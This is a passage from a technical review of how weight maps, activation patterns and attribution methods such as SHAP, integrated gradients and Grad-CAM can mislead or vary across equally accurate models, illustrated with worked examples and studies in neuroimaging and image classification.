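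Their activation patterns looked very similar, and both showed age effects in areas that the model could not have used. Mauri and colleagues conclude that the transformation can be "highly misleading" as an account of how a model makes its predictions.

Adding one input to the head-motion example reproduces this. Let input 3 be a second, noiseless measurement of the score. A model with weights (1, 1, 0) uses only the first two inputs, and a model with weights (0, 0, 1) uses only the third. Both predict perfectly, and both have the pattern (1, 0, 1). If the device that measures input 3 breaks, the first model still predicts perfectly, but the second becomes useless. An auditor could learn this from the weights but not from the pattern.

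The objection is right, but it counts against only one use of the pattern. The map that Mauri and colleagues recommend for interpretation has the same property, because they regress each voxel on actual age and the result doesn't depend on which voxels their predictor uses. They handle this sensibly by also computing the weights and presenting them as a separate map.

Weights describe how a model turns inputs into a prediction, while patterns describe which inputs rise and fall with that prediction. If the prediction is accurate, the pattern also shows roughly which inputs are associated with the target. The pattern is less informative about the target if the prediction is poor, and Haufe and colleagues advise judging a pattern together with its model's accuracy.

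Researchers do confuse weights with associations. In *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish self-identified African American and white American participants by their brain connectivity. They used the activation patterns to report which connections "contributed most to the prediction". The patterns support the claim that these connections differ between the groups, and the regional maps from two separate cohorts had a correlation of 0.73. But the patterns can't show which connections the models relied on.

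A pattern doesn't show causes either. Suppose people who move more in the scanner tend to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.3 between motion and score. The perfect model still has weights of 1 and 1, but the pattern becomes (1.3, −0.3). Head motion now has a positive weight and a negative pattern value, and both are correct. The negative value might reflect age, tiredness or anything else that affects both motion and performance.

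Haufe and colleagues introduce interpretability with the example of a surgeon who must decide where it is safe to cut. An activation pattern would be a better guide than a weight map, because it would not point to tissue that only records noise. It would still be a poor guide, because an area can carry a signal that it receives from elsewhere, and removing that area might not harm the function in question.

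### How reproducible weights and patterns are

Two large studies have compared how well weights and patterns replicate in new people. Both predict behaviour from functional connectivity, the correlation over time between the activity of two brain regions. Each input is the correlation for one pair of regions, so the map is a matrix of connections, and there are far more connections than participants.

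Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, repeatedly drew 400 unrelated young adults and split them into halves of 200. They fitted the same model to each half, using 70,500 connections, and measured the agreement between the two maps with an intraclass correlation. This is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones. (They standardised the maps first, which makes it equal to the ordinary correlation.)

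For crystallised intelligence, which they measured with a vocabulary test, the agreement was as follows:

| Model | Weights | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Ridge | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.25 | 0.39 |

(Kernel ridge regression predicts a person's score from the scores of people with similar connectivity. The version here is equivalent to a linear model, so it also has weights.)

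Randomness in the fitting did not cause the disagreement. When Tian and Zalesky refitted the lasso or ridge to the same people from different starting points, the agreement exceeded 0.99. Each half of the sample therefore had an essentially unique solution, but the two solutions had little in common. Poor prediction does not fully explain the disagreement either, because ridge predicted sex well, with a correlation of 0.73 between predicted and actual values, yet the agreement between its weight maps was only 0.34.

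They also confirmed that comparing maps from overlapping cross-validation folds, as many studies do, inflates the agreement.

Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, repeated the exercise with 5,260 children, in halves of about 2,630. They predicted 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health. These are the averages for the 16 cognitive measures:

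| Model | Accuracy (correlation) | Agreement of weights | Agreement of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Lasso | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.20 | (no weights) | 0.76 |

Increasing the sample to thousands of participants barely improved the agreement of the weights. With kernel ridge regression, patterns from a sample of 200 agreed better than weights from the full sample. The kernel ridge patterns agreed less for personality (0.57) and mental health (0.53), which were harder to predict.

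The studies disagree about the simplest alternative, a separate test of each connection. Tian and Zalesky found these univariate statistics the most reliable, though still below 0.4 for cognition. Chen, Ooi and colleagues found them less reliable than patterns, at 0.58 for cognition. Sample size is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because patterns were more reliable at every sample size in the second study. The studies differed in participants' ages and in scanning time, which was about an hour per person in the first and at most twenty minutes in the second. Neither study shows which difference matters.

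Some of the patterns' advantage is algebraic, because they shrink the directions in which connectivity hardly varies, where weights are noisiest. This shrinkage can also make patterns agree for reasons that have little to do with behaviour. If one direction has far more variance than the rest, nearly every pattern will resemble that direction or its negative, so even unrelated patterns can have a correlation close to 1 or −1. This may be why agreement between Tian and Zalesky's patterns varied so much. For ridge regression models of crystallised intelligence, the standard deviation of agreement across splits was 0.18 for patterns and 0.04 for weights.

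Agreement between models calls for the same caution. Chen, Ooi and colleagues report correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the patterns of their four models. But linear models that make similar predictions must have similar patterns, so their agreement is not independent evidence for any one connection.

Behaviours that were predicted more accurately also had more reliable maps. Across the 36 measures, the correlation between accuracy and reliability was 0.78 for kernel ridge patterns and 0.97 for kernel ridge weights. There was no clear relationship between accuracy and reliability across models. For example, ridge predicted cognition better than kernel ridge but had less reliable maps.

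### Attribution methods and planted suppressors

A neural network can also use suppressors, and most attribution methods will highlight them. To see why, suppose that in the head-motion model, score and motion are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a person has a score of 2 and head motion of 1, so both inputs equal 1.

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 (head motion) |
|---|---|---|
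| Input gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP, replacing absent inputs by their averages | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP, estimating absent inputs from those present | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

The second version of SHAP still gives credit to the suppressor, head motion, even though it takes the correlation between the inputs into account. Head motion gets no credit when SHAP adds it first, because on its own it doesn't change the expected score. But when SHAP adds it after input 1, the expected score rises from 0.5 to 2, so it gets a credit of 1.5. SHAP averages the two credits to get 0.75.

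Wilming, Budding, Haufe and colleagues (2022) tested this systematically in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They generated data in which they knew every statistical relationship, including which inputs were suppressors, and proposed that an input can count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By this standard, most of the methods they tried, including LIME and SHAP, failed to distinguish important inputs from suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, a follow-up by Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), derived formulas for a two-input classification problem and reached the same conclusion for most of the methods it covered.

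Whether this is an error depends on what the map is for. The model in the table does use head motion. If someone replaced each person's motion reading with another person's, the model's mean squared error would rise from 0 to 2, twice the variance of the score. A method meant to show what the model depends on would therefore be wrong to assign head motion a zero. Mauri and colleagues object to activation patterns for the same reason.

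A doctor or scientist, however, usually reads a saliency map to learn about the disease. For that reader, a bright suppressor is a false positive even if the map describes the model perfectly. The tests are therefore convincing evidence against a common way of reading saliency maps, but much weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the network.

The proposed standard also has trouble with non-linear problems. Suppose two pixels are each 1 or −1 at random, and the class depends on whether they are equal. Neither pixel is associated with the class by itself, but together they determine it. A rule that excludes every input without its own association would exclude both. A more lenient rule that accepts inputs that are informative in combination with others would also accept suppressors such as head motion, which is informative in combination with input 1. Separating the two cases requires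 a further criterion, such as whether an input's partner is informative alone.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024) moved to non-linear problems in *XAI-TRIS*, a set of image benchmarks with one linear and three non-linear tasks. The designers choose which pixels matter in each image, so they don't have to infer this from single-pixel associations. Popular attribution methods often did no better than random maps or simple edge detectors, and different network architectures could produce very different maps for the same task.

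*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the activation pattern to neural networks. It starts with a linear approximation of the network near one image, such as the one LIME fits, and converts the weights into a local pattern. On the *XAI-TRIS* tasks, this method marked fewer irrelevant pixels than the other methods did. The objection of Mauri and colleagues also applies here, because a local pattern can highlight a pixel that the network does not use if that pixel is correlated with pixels it does use.

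## What a network's predictions leave undetermined about its gradients

Suppressor variables can mislead a reader even when only one model fits the data. Neural networks also have the earlier problem of many models fitting equally well, but in a different form. In linear regression, the gradient saliency map shows the coefficients themselves, which the data may not determine. A network's gradient map depends only on the function its weights compute, so it can be well determined even when the weights are not. It can also be undetermined for reasons that don't arise in regression.

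### Different weights, same function

In a network with one layer of 100 hidden units, each unit adds up the pixels using its incoming weights, adds a bias, replaces a negative total with zero, and passes on the result multiplied by an outgoing weight. Swapping two units along with their weights and biases changes the list of weights but not the output, and the units can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the output either.

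The weights are therefore non-identifiable, however much data the analyst collects. This alone is no reason to distrust a gradient map, because all these networks have the same gradient. A derivative depends only on a function's values at nearby points, so if two functions agree throughout an open set (a region in which every point has some room around it in all directions), their gradients are equal there wherever they exist.

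Grad-CAM can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, because it uses the feature maps of one chosen layer, and these can differ between the networks. Other methods depend on how the pixel values are encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that read handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. The second network's bias cancels the shift, so both networks give the same output for the same picture. Their raw gradients are identical, but gradient times input differs, and so do integrated gradients that start from an all-zero image.

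In the three-pixel example, the smallest perfect fit has coefficients (⅓, ⅔, ⅓), so gradient times input for the image (1, 1, 0) is (⅓, ⅔, 0). If we record every pixel one unit lower and raise the intercept to compensate, the same image becomes (0, 0, −1) and the map becomes (0, 0, −⅓). The map now highlights the third pixel instead of the second, although the model's predictions are the same.

### Gradients that point away from the data

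Agreement on every realistic image is weaker than agreement on an open set if realistic images fill only a thin part of the space of all pixel combinations. Suppose every image in the three-pixel example has the form a(1, 1, 0) + b(0, 1, 1). All of them lie in the plane where x₁ − x₂ + x₃ = 0. Compare two models:

- Model A outputs (x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)/3.
- Model B outputs the same plus c·tanh(x₁ − x₂ + x₃), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has value 0 and slope 1 at zero.

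The added term is zero on every image in the plane, so the two models make identical predictions there. The term's gradient is c(1, −1, 1). With c = ⅔, the gradient map on every image is (⅓, ⅔, ⅓) for model A and (1, 0, 1) for model B.

The predictions do determine the slope along the plane. Any model that matches A on the plane has a gradient w with w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 1, the same two sums that the data determined in the regression. On a curved surface, the predictions determine the slope along the tangent plane at each point.

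The table compares attribution methods on the image (1, 1, 0) with c = ⅔, assuming that a and b vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (0.33, 0.67, 0.33) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (0.33, 0.67, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | (0.33, 0.67, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| SHAP, replacing absent pixels by zero | (0.33, 0.67, 0) | (0.84, 0.16, 0) |
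| SHAP, estimating absent pixels from those present | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Activation pattern | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1, 0.5) |

Integrated gradients changes even though every image on its path lies in the plane, because it uses the slope in each pixel's direction, which points out of the plane. The simpler version of SHAP evaluates the models on images outside the plane, such as (1, 0, 0). LIME has the same weakness because it hides parts of the image. Grad-CAM can also be affected if the feature maps of real images lie near a surface of their own.

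The last two methods use only predictions on realistic images, so they can't distinguish the models. For this reason, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends keeping perturbed images close to real ones, but it warns that doing so requires an additional model, which must then be validated.

Model B's gradient still correctly describes model B. For the image (1, 0, 0), A outputs 0.33 and B outputs 0.84, so anyone who can run the models can distinguish them with one query. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, likewise treat identifiability as relative to the available interactions. They compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Someone who has the network can identify its gradient, which its predictions on real images alone do not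 determine.

Researchers don't know how close real photographs come to such a surface, but they have run into the problem in practice. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes training varied models by requiring their gradients to be at right angles to one another. Models can meet this requirement and still make identical predictions on every natural image, because their gradients may differ only in directions that point away from the data. The paper therefore adds a penalty on the part of each gradient that lies in those directions.

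Bordt, Akata and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, estimated the surface with a generative model for five kinds of image, including chest X-rays. Attributions that aligned more closely with the surface looked more structured and explanatory. Integrated gradients and gradient times input tended to align more closely than raw gradients. Good accuracy on new images did not guarantee close alignment, but adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network) improved alignment on every dataset.

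Keeping only the part of the gradient along the surface gives a map that the predictions determine. For model B, this turns (1, 0, 1) into (⅓, ⅔, ⅓), the gradient of model A. This map would suit someone who wants to know what all the good models share, but an auditor who expects damaged or unusual images needs the discarded part of the gradient.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Classifiers have a further freedom, which doesn't depend on where the images lie. A network with C classes computes a score fᵢ(x) for each, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

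pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C)).

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every possible image, but each logit's gradient shifts by ∇g. Srinivas and Fleuret point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) that g can be any function, so the gradient of a single logit can be made to look like anything.

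For example, let the logit for "cat" be x₁ and the logit for "dog" be −x₁. The gradient map for "cat" is (1, 0, 0). Adding 10x₃ to both logits changes the map to (1, 0, 10), so the third pixel looks ten times as important as the first even though it has no influence on the probabilities.

A network can add the same function of the input to every logit without extra capacity. Its last layer usually computes each logit as wᵢ·h(x) + bᵢ, where h(x) is the previous layer's output. Adding the same vector u to every wᵢ adds u·h(x) to every logit.

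The problem affects any method applied to a single logit, including the input gradient and Grad-CAM in their usual forms. It also affects integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME if the analyst explains a logit instead of a probability. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard image classifier. After an alteration that left the probabilities unchanged, heat maps from the logits highlighted the upper left corner whichever class the network assigned, while heat maps from the probabilities did not change.

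That alteration was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could also end with the same probabilities near an image and very different logit gradients. The possibility alone doesn't show how often this happens.

There is a simple remedy, which is to explain a quantity from which g cancels. The difference between two logits is one such quantity. In the example its gradient is (2, 0, 0) with or without the shift. Another is the logarithm of the class probability, whose gradient is

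∇log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − (p₁∇f₁ + … + p_C∇f_C).

This gradient becomes very small when the network is almost certain. If the probability of "cat" is 0.999, the gradient is only (0.002, 0, 0). With two classes, rescaling the map for display fixes this. With more classes, the shape of the map depends on which other classes hold most of the remaining probability, and the analyst may prefer to choose explicitly which classes to compare.

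The remedy doesn't fix gradients that point away from the data. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that the gradient of the training loss, which doesn't depend on g, can differ greatly between models with similar losses.

Logit gradients often look sensible, which is puzzling if they can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logits also carry information about what images of each class look like. When all classes are equally common, one can read exp(fᵢ(x)) as an unnormalised probability density for images of class i. The logit gradient then points towards images more typical of that class. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that saliency maps look structured when this implicit density resembles the real one.

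To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that brings the implicit density closer to that of the data. The gradients became more structured, while training that worsened the match made them less so. The extra term also lowered test accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. The experiment shows that the density can shape the gradients, but they acknowledge that its role in ordinary training is still a conjecture. If they are right, a convincing outline of a cat in a saliency map may show what the network has learned about cats in general, including features that play no part in telling cats from dogs.

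### What training never changes

The starting weights can decide what the data leave open. Linear regression shows this exactly. Suppose an analyst fits the coefficients by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the squared error. With step size η, each step is

β ← β + ηXᵀ(y − Xβ).

Each step of gradient descent changes β by a weighted sum of the images, so the change lies in the row space and the null-space part of β keeps its starting value. If the steps are small enough to converge, the result is the perfect fit with the smallest norm plus the null-space part of the starting point.

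In the three-pixel example, starting from zero gives (⅓, ⅔, ⅓), the answer that ridge regression approaches as its penalty becomes very weak. Now start from (0.3, 0, 0). Its product with v = (1, −1, 1) is 0.3, and v has a squared length of 3, so its null-space part is 0.1v. Gradient descent ends at

(0.333, 0.667, 0.333) + 0.1 × (1, −1, 1) = (0.433, 0.567, 0.433).

Both answers fit the data perfectly. The argument also holds when training uses random batches of images, because each step still adds a weighted sum of images, but it fails for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each coefficient separately.

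Weight decay shrinks all coefficients a little at every step. With strength λ, the update becomes

β ← (1 − ηλ)β + ηXᵀ(y − Xβ),

so each step multiplies the null-space part by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, this factor is 0.999. After 100 steps the fit is practically finished, but 90 per cent of the starting null-space part remains. After 1,000 steps 37 per cent remains. The limit is the ridge solution, but an analyst who stops when the error stops falling will still see the starting point in the map.

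*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies networks with one hidden layer trained on data in a linear subspace. Without weight decay, training doesn't change the part of each hidden unit's incoming weights that is perpendicular to the subspace. It does change the outgoing weights, so the gradient perpendicular to the subspace depends on both random starting values and learned weights. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on squared weights lower an upper bound on this part of the gradient.

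*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) shows that in networks with several layers but no non-linear units, a stronger weight decay penalty more quickly removed the error in directions absent from the data, but left a larger regression error.

The logit shift depends on initialisation in a similar way. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the last-layer weights wᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h(x), where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The pᵢ and the yᵢ both sum to 1, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes, and plain gradient descent leaves w₁ + … + w_C at its random starting value. The part that all the logits share comes from applying this untrained sum to the learned features h(x). Weight decay gradually removes the sum.

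### Where the analogy with regression ends

The coefficients of a linear regression are undetermined when there are more pixels than images, but many networks train on more images than pixels. CIFAR-10, for instance, has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each. A linear regression on that many images might have a small null space or none.

Collecting more images doesn't determine a network's gradient, because the network's function can bend between them. For example, if a single pixel takes only whole-number values and the data include all of them, the functions x and x + sin(πx)/π agree on every observation. The first has slope 1 everywhere, while the second has slope 2 at even values and 0 at odd ones. The slope is therefore undetermined even with one pixel and unlimited observations. The analyst can exclude the second function only by assuming that the true function doesn't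 oscillate between the observed values.

When images hardly vary in some direction, the data poorly determine the network's gradient in that direction, just as they poorly determine the coefficients in regression. Approximate agreement between two models' outputs on all possible inputs doesn't guarantee similar gradients either. For example, adding 0.01·tanh(100(x₁ − x₂ + x₃)) to model A changes no output by more than 0.01, but it shifts the gradient by (1, −1, 1) on the plane x₁ − x₂ + x₃ = 0.

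The training procedure may still favour smooth functions and so produce similar gradients each time the network is trained. Measuring how much the gradients actually differ requires retraining the network, because the algebra shows only which differences are possible.

### An impossibility theorem

So far, the doubt has concerned which of several networks the data support. A map can also be a poor guide to the one network it describes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

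- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the output for the image minus the average output over a set of reference images.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of functions of single pixels, each pixel's attribution is what the method would give for that pixel's function alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties under mild smoothness conditions, and so does SHAP when it replaces absent pixels by reference values.

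Suppose a user wants to know whether raising one pixel slightly would raise or lower the output. The image has a single pixel with value x = 1, and the reference value is 0. One model outputs x − 1 for x between 0.9 and 1.1, and below 0.9 its graph is a straight line that reaches 0 at x = 0. A second model outputs the negative of the first. Completeness requires the pixel's attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is zero for both models. But raising the pixel slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

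The theorem generalises this construction. It applies to any image, any pixel, any neighbourhood of that pixel's value and any two behaviours that the model might show within that neighbourhood. If a rule uses the map to decide between the two behaviours, its lowest success rate among models with the first and its lowest among models with the second add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

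The first assumption is that some reference values lie outside the neighbourhood but within the range of possible pixel values. The second is that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions that behave as specified inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Networks of reasonable size usually meet this second condition.

The theorem does not cover linear models, for which most methods recover the behaviour correctly. It also excludes the plain gradient, LIME and Grad-CAM, which are not both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can reliably distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one if the neighbourhood is small enough. They expect a similar impossibility result for the version of SHAP that estimates absent pixels from those present, but it would need a different proof.

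A rule can fail this worst-case standard because of models that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add results on average performance. For models of the form ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, a complete and linear method gets the sign of the slope at x = 1 wrong more than a quarter of the time. (This holds for reference values with mean 0 and variance between ½ and 1.)

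They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test of whether the output rises with a feature, or is sensitive to it at all. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test changed one pixel at a time by up to a tenth of its range, whereas most people use a saliency map to find a region, so the result is weaker evidence against that use.

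Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question and querying the network directly. To learn whether a watermark of ten pixels affects the output, a user can change those pixels in many ways and compare the outputs. They calculate that, if there is a limit on how steep the function can be, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a dependence of a specified size more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this works only for narrow questions.

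*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that it is unsurprising when a list of scores fails to describe a complicated function. It proves an impossibility result even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and a positive result for attributions that score groups of features instead of single ones. Scoring groups resembles the earlier move in regression from single pixels to clusters.

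Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, deal with feature rankings across models. They call a ranking faithful if it reflects the model, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it ranks every feature. (Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense.) If two good models rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can have all three properties. The proof is four lines long, and they verified it with the proof checker Lean.

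In the three-pixel example, two perfect fits, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), give opposite rankings, with the middle pixel first in one and last in the other. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of many retrained models and reporting ties. Averaging these two maps gives (½, ½, ½), a tie that reflects the conflicting rankings. However, this average describes neither model, and an average over retrained models depends on which models the training procedure tends to produce.

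### Maps that are identifiable under added assumptions

With enough assumptions, a map can be identifiable even for a flexible network. Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025) prove such a result in *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* for recordings over time, such as the activity of many neurons in a moving animal. Their maps are meant to show which neurons carry information about which hidden factors, such as position or speed.

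They assume that the recording x is a function g of hidden factors z, and that different values of z always produce different recordings. Each factor must also change over time in a specified random way, independently of the others given the previous moment. Some factors may correspond to variables the experimenter has measured.

The method then has three steps:

1. Train a network f to recover the factors by contrastive learning, which places related moments close together in the network's output and unrelated ones far apart.
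2. Penalise the size of the network's Jacobian J_f, the matrix of its gradients with respect to the inputs.
3. Calculate the pseudo-inverse of J_f, which converts a description of how factors depend on neurons into one of how neurons depend on factors.

With unlimited data and a network that minimises the criterion, this matrix has zeros in the same places as the true Jacobian of g. The pattern of connections is therefore identifiable, but their strengths are not.

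The three-pixel example shows the effect of the penalty. Factor a affects the first two pixels, and factor b affects the last two. Many networks recover both factors perfectly, including one that reads a from the first pixel and b from the third. The pseudo-inverse of that network's Jacobian wrongly implies that neither factor affects the middle pixel. Among the networks that recover both factors, the one with the smallest Jacobian has gradients (⅔, ⅓, −⅓) for a and (−⅓, ⅓, ⅔) for b. These gradients link every pixel to both factors, but the pseudo-inverse gives (1, 1, 0) for a and (0, 1, 1) for b, which are the true connections.

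The penalty sets the part of the gradient that points away from the data to zero, as ridge regression does. This is harmless here because the goal is to describe how the factors produce the data, and the data never leave the surface. Like the activation pattern, the result describes how the inputs depend on other variables, not how a model uses them.

Schneider and colleagues tested the method on ten artificial datasets of 100,000 samples each. They scored how well each map separated real connections from absent ones, where 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect separation. The full method scored 98.2 per cent, and plain gradients from an ordinary supervised network scored 79.2 per cent. Adding the same Jacobian penalty to the supervised network raised its score to 93.0 per cent, so much of the improvement came from the penalty alone.

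These datasets were built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so they test the theorem but not whether real brains meet its conditions. On simulated recordings of 400 neurons, several combinations of methods reached 100 per cent, so that test was too easy to distinguish them. Schneider and colleagues state that their map describes the process behind the data, not a particular model. Their map would not help someone audit an existing image classifier, whose outputs are not guaranteed to correspond to the factors behind the images.

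### Several circuits in one small network

Looking inside the network doesn't necessarily produce a unique explanation either. Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the algorithm a network carries out and where in the network each part of it is. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether only one explanation meets the field's criteria in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to examine every circuit, meaning every sub-network that connects the inputs to the output.

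One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, the units in each circuit could be read as logic gates in 535.8 different ways consistent with their activity, for a total of 45,543 readings. Many of these readings are incompatible with each other. For example, "either input but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" both describe XOR, but they involve different intermediate steps.

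Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that responded to interventions exactly as an algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm, so the search did not single out one explanation.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These are toy problems, and nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at scale should explain why.

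This non-uniqueness arises because many explanations satisfy the criteria, not because data were scarce. The weights and the function were completely known. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one answer, and Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out.

They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If it only has to predict the network's behaviour, several explanations may work equally well. The choice matters more to someone who wants to remove a behaviour by disabling a unit, because another circuit that doesn't use that unit may still produce the behaviour.

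## Retraining experiments: equally accurate networks with different maps

Researchers measure how much the maps of equally accurate networks differ in practice by training the same network many times, changing only the random choices made during training, and comparing the maps for the same image.

### Thirty networks and one set of photographs

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. They used Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes such as churches, golf balls and English springer spaniels. The copies differed in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. Their validation accuracy ranged only from 87.4 to 89.1 per cent.

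For a given image, let μ be the average of the 30 maps and σ the standard deviation at each pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. At a ratio of 1, the networks' maps vary as much as they have in common. The ratio also gives a rough idea of how alike two maps are. On average, the product of two networks' maps is ‖μ‖² and the squared length of one map is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², so their cosine similarity is about SNR²/(1 + SNR²).

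| Method (ResNet18, Imagenette) | SNR | Approximate similarity of two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

(DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit with its activity for a reference image. SmoothGrad averages a map over copies of the image with random noise added. Here it averages integrated gradients.)

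For the input gradient, the noise is about 70 per cent larger than the signal, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.6. Unrelated maps would have a ratio of about 0.18, because 30 random maps don't cancel exactly when averaged, so the networks' maps do have something in common. But in one photograph of a golf ball, which Woerl and colleagues picked for its variability, the area that a single network's gradient highlighted hardly overlapped with the area highlighted in the average map. They found no relation between an image's ratio and how well the networks classified it.

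They suggest that SHAP may have the lowest ratio because it responds most specifically to the features each network uses, which would make real differences between networks more visible. Another possible reason is that SHAP usually relies on random sampling, so two maps of the same network can also differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* tested this on tabular data by repeating the SHAP estimate for one model, and found a variance of 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. Images have far more inputs, so sampling noise could matter more there.

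The high ratio for Grad-CAM also calls for some caution. The standard version keeps only positive values, which alone raises the ratio. Even if every network produced unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1, the ratio would be 1.73. Grad-CAM's top-layer maps also have very low resolution, so they can't show disagreements about fine detail. Even so, Woerl and colleagues found pairs of these maps different enough to suggest different interpretations.

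The study takes all its input gradients from logits, so some of the measured noise may lie in the part of the gradient that all classes share, which does not affect the probabilities. Repeating the measurement on the difference between two logits would show how much of the noise does.

### Depth, width and non-linear units

Woerl and colleagues then trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel pictures of clothing. They varied the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of channels from 4 to 128, and trained 20 networks for each design.

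- Wider networks had less noisy gradients. The ratio rose roughly with the square root of the width, as one would expect if many parallel paths through the network average out.
- Deeper networks had noisier gradients.
- Non-linear units had the largest effect. Adding either ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) or max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood) lowered the ratio sharply.

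The simplest linear networks had by far the highest ratios. This fits the regression theory, because 48,000 training images of 784 pixels leave a linear classifier little freedom. Woerl and colleagues attribute the small remaining noise to incomplete optimisation. The part common to all logits could also contribute, since training may leave it close to its random starting value.

The noise doesn't seem to come from one unusual training recipe. A different optimiser gave slightly less accurate networks and a ratio of 0.79. Changing the type of normalisation layer made almost no difference (0.694 against 0.702).

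### Which random choices matter

When Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same starting weights, the ratio rose only from 0.694 to 0.830. By the approximation above, the similarity between two networks' maps rose from about 0.33 to 0.41. Most of the variation therefore remained even though the networks now differed only in the randomness of training, such as the order of the images, so "initialisation noise" is a slightly misleading name for this variation.

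Apicella and colleagues separated the sources of randomness more systematically. Within each of their pools, the networks differed only in the starting weights, only in the data order, only in the pattern of dropout (a technique that switches off random units during training), or in all three. They used five datasets:

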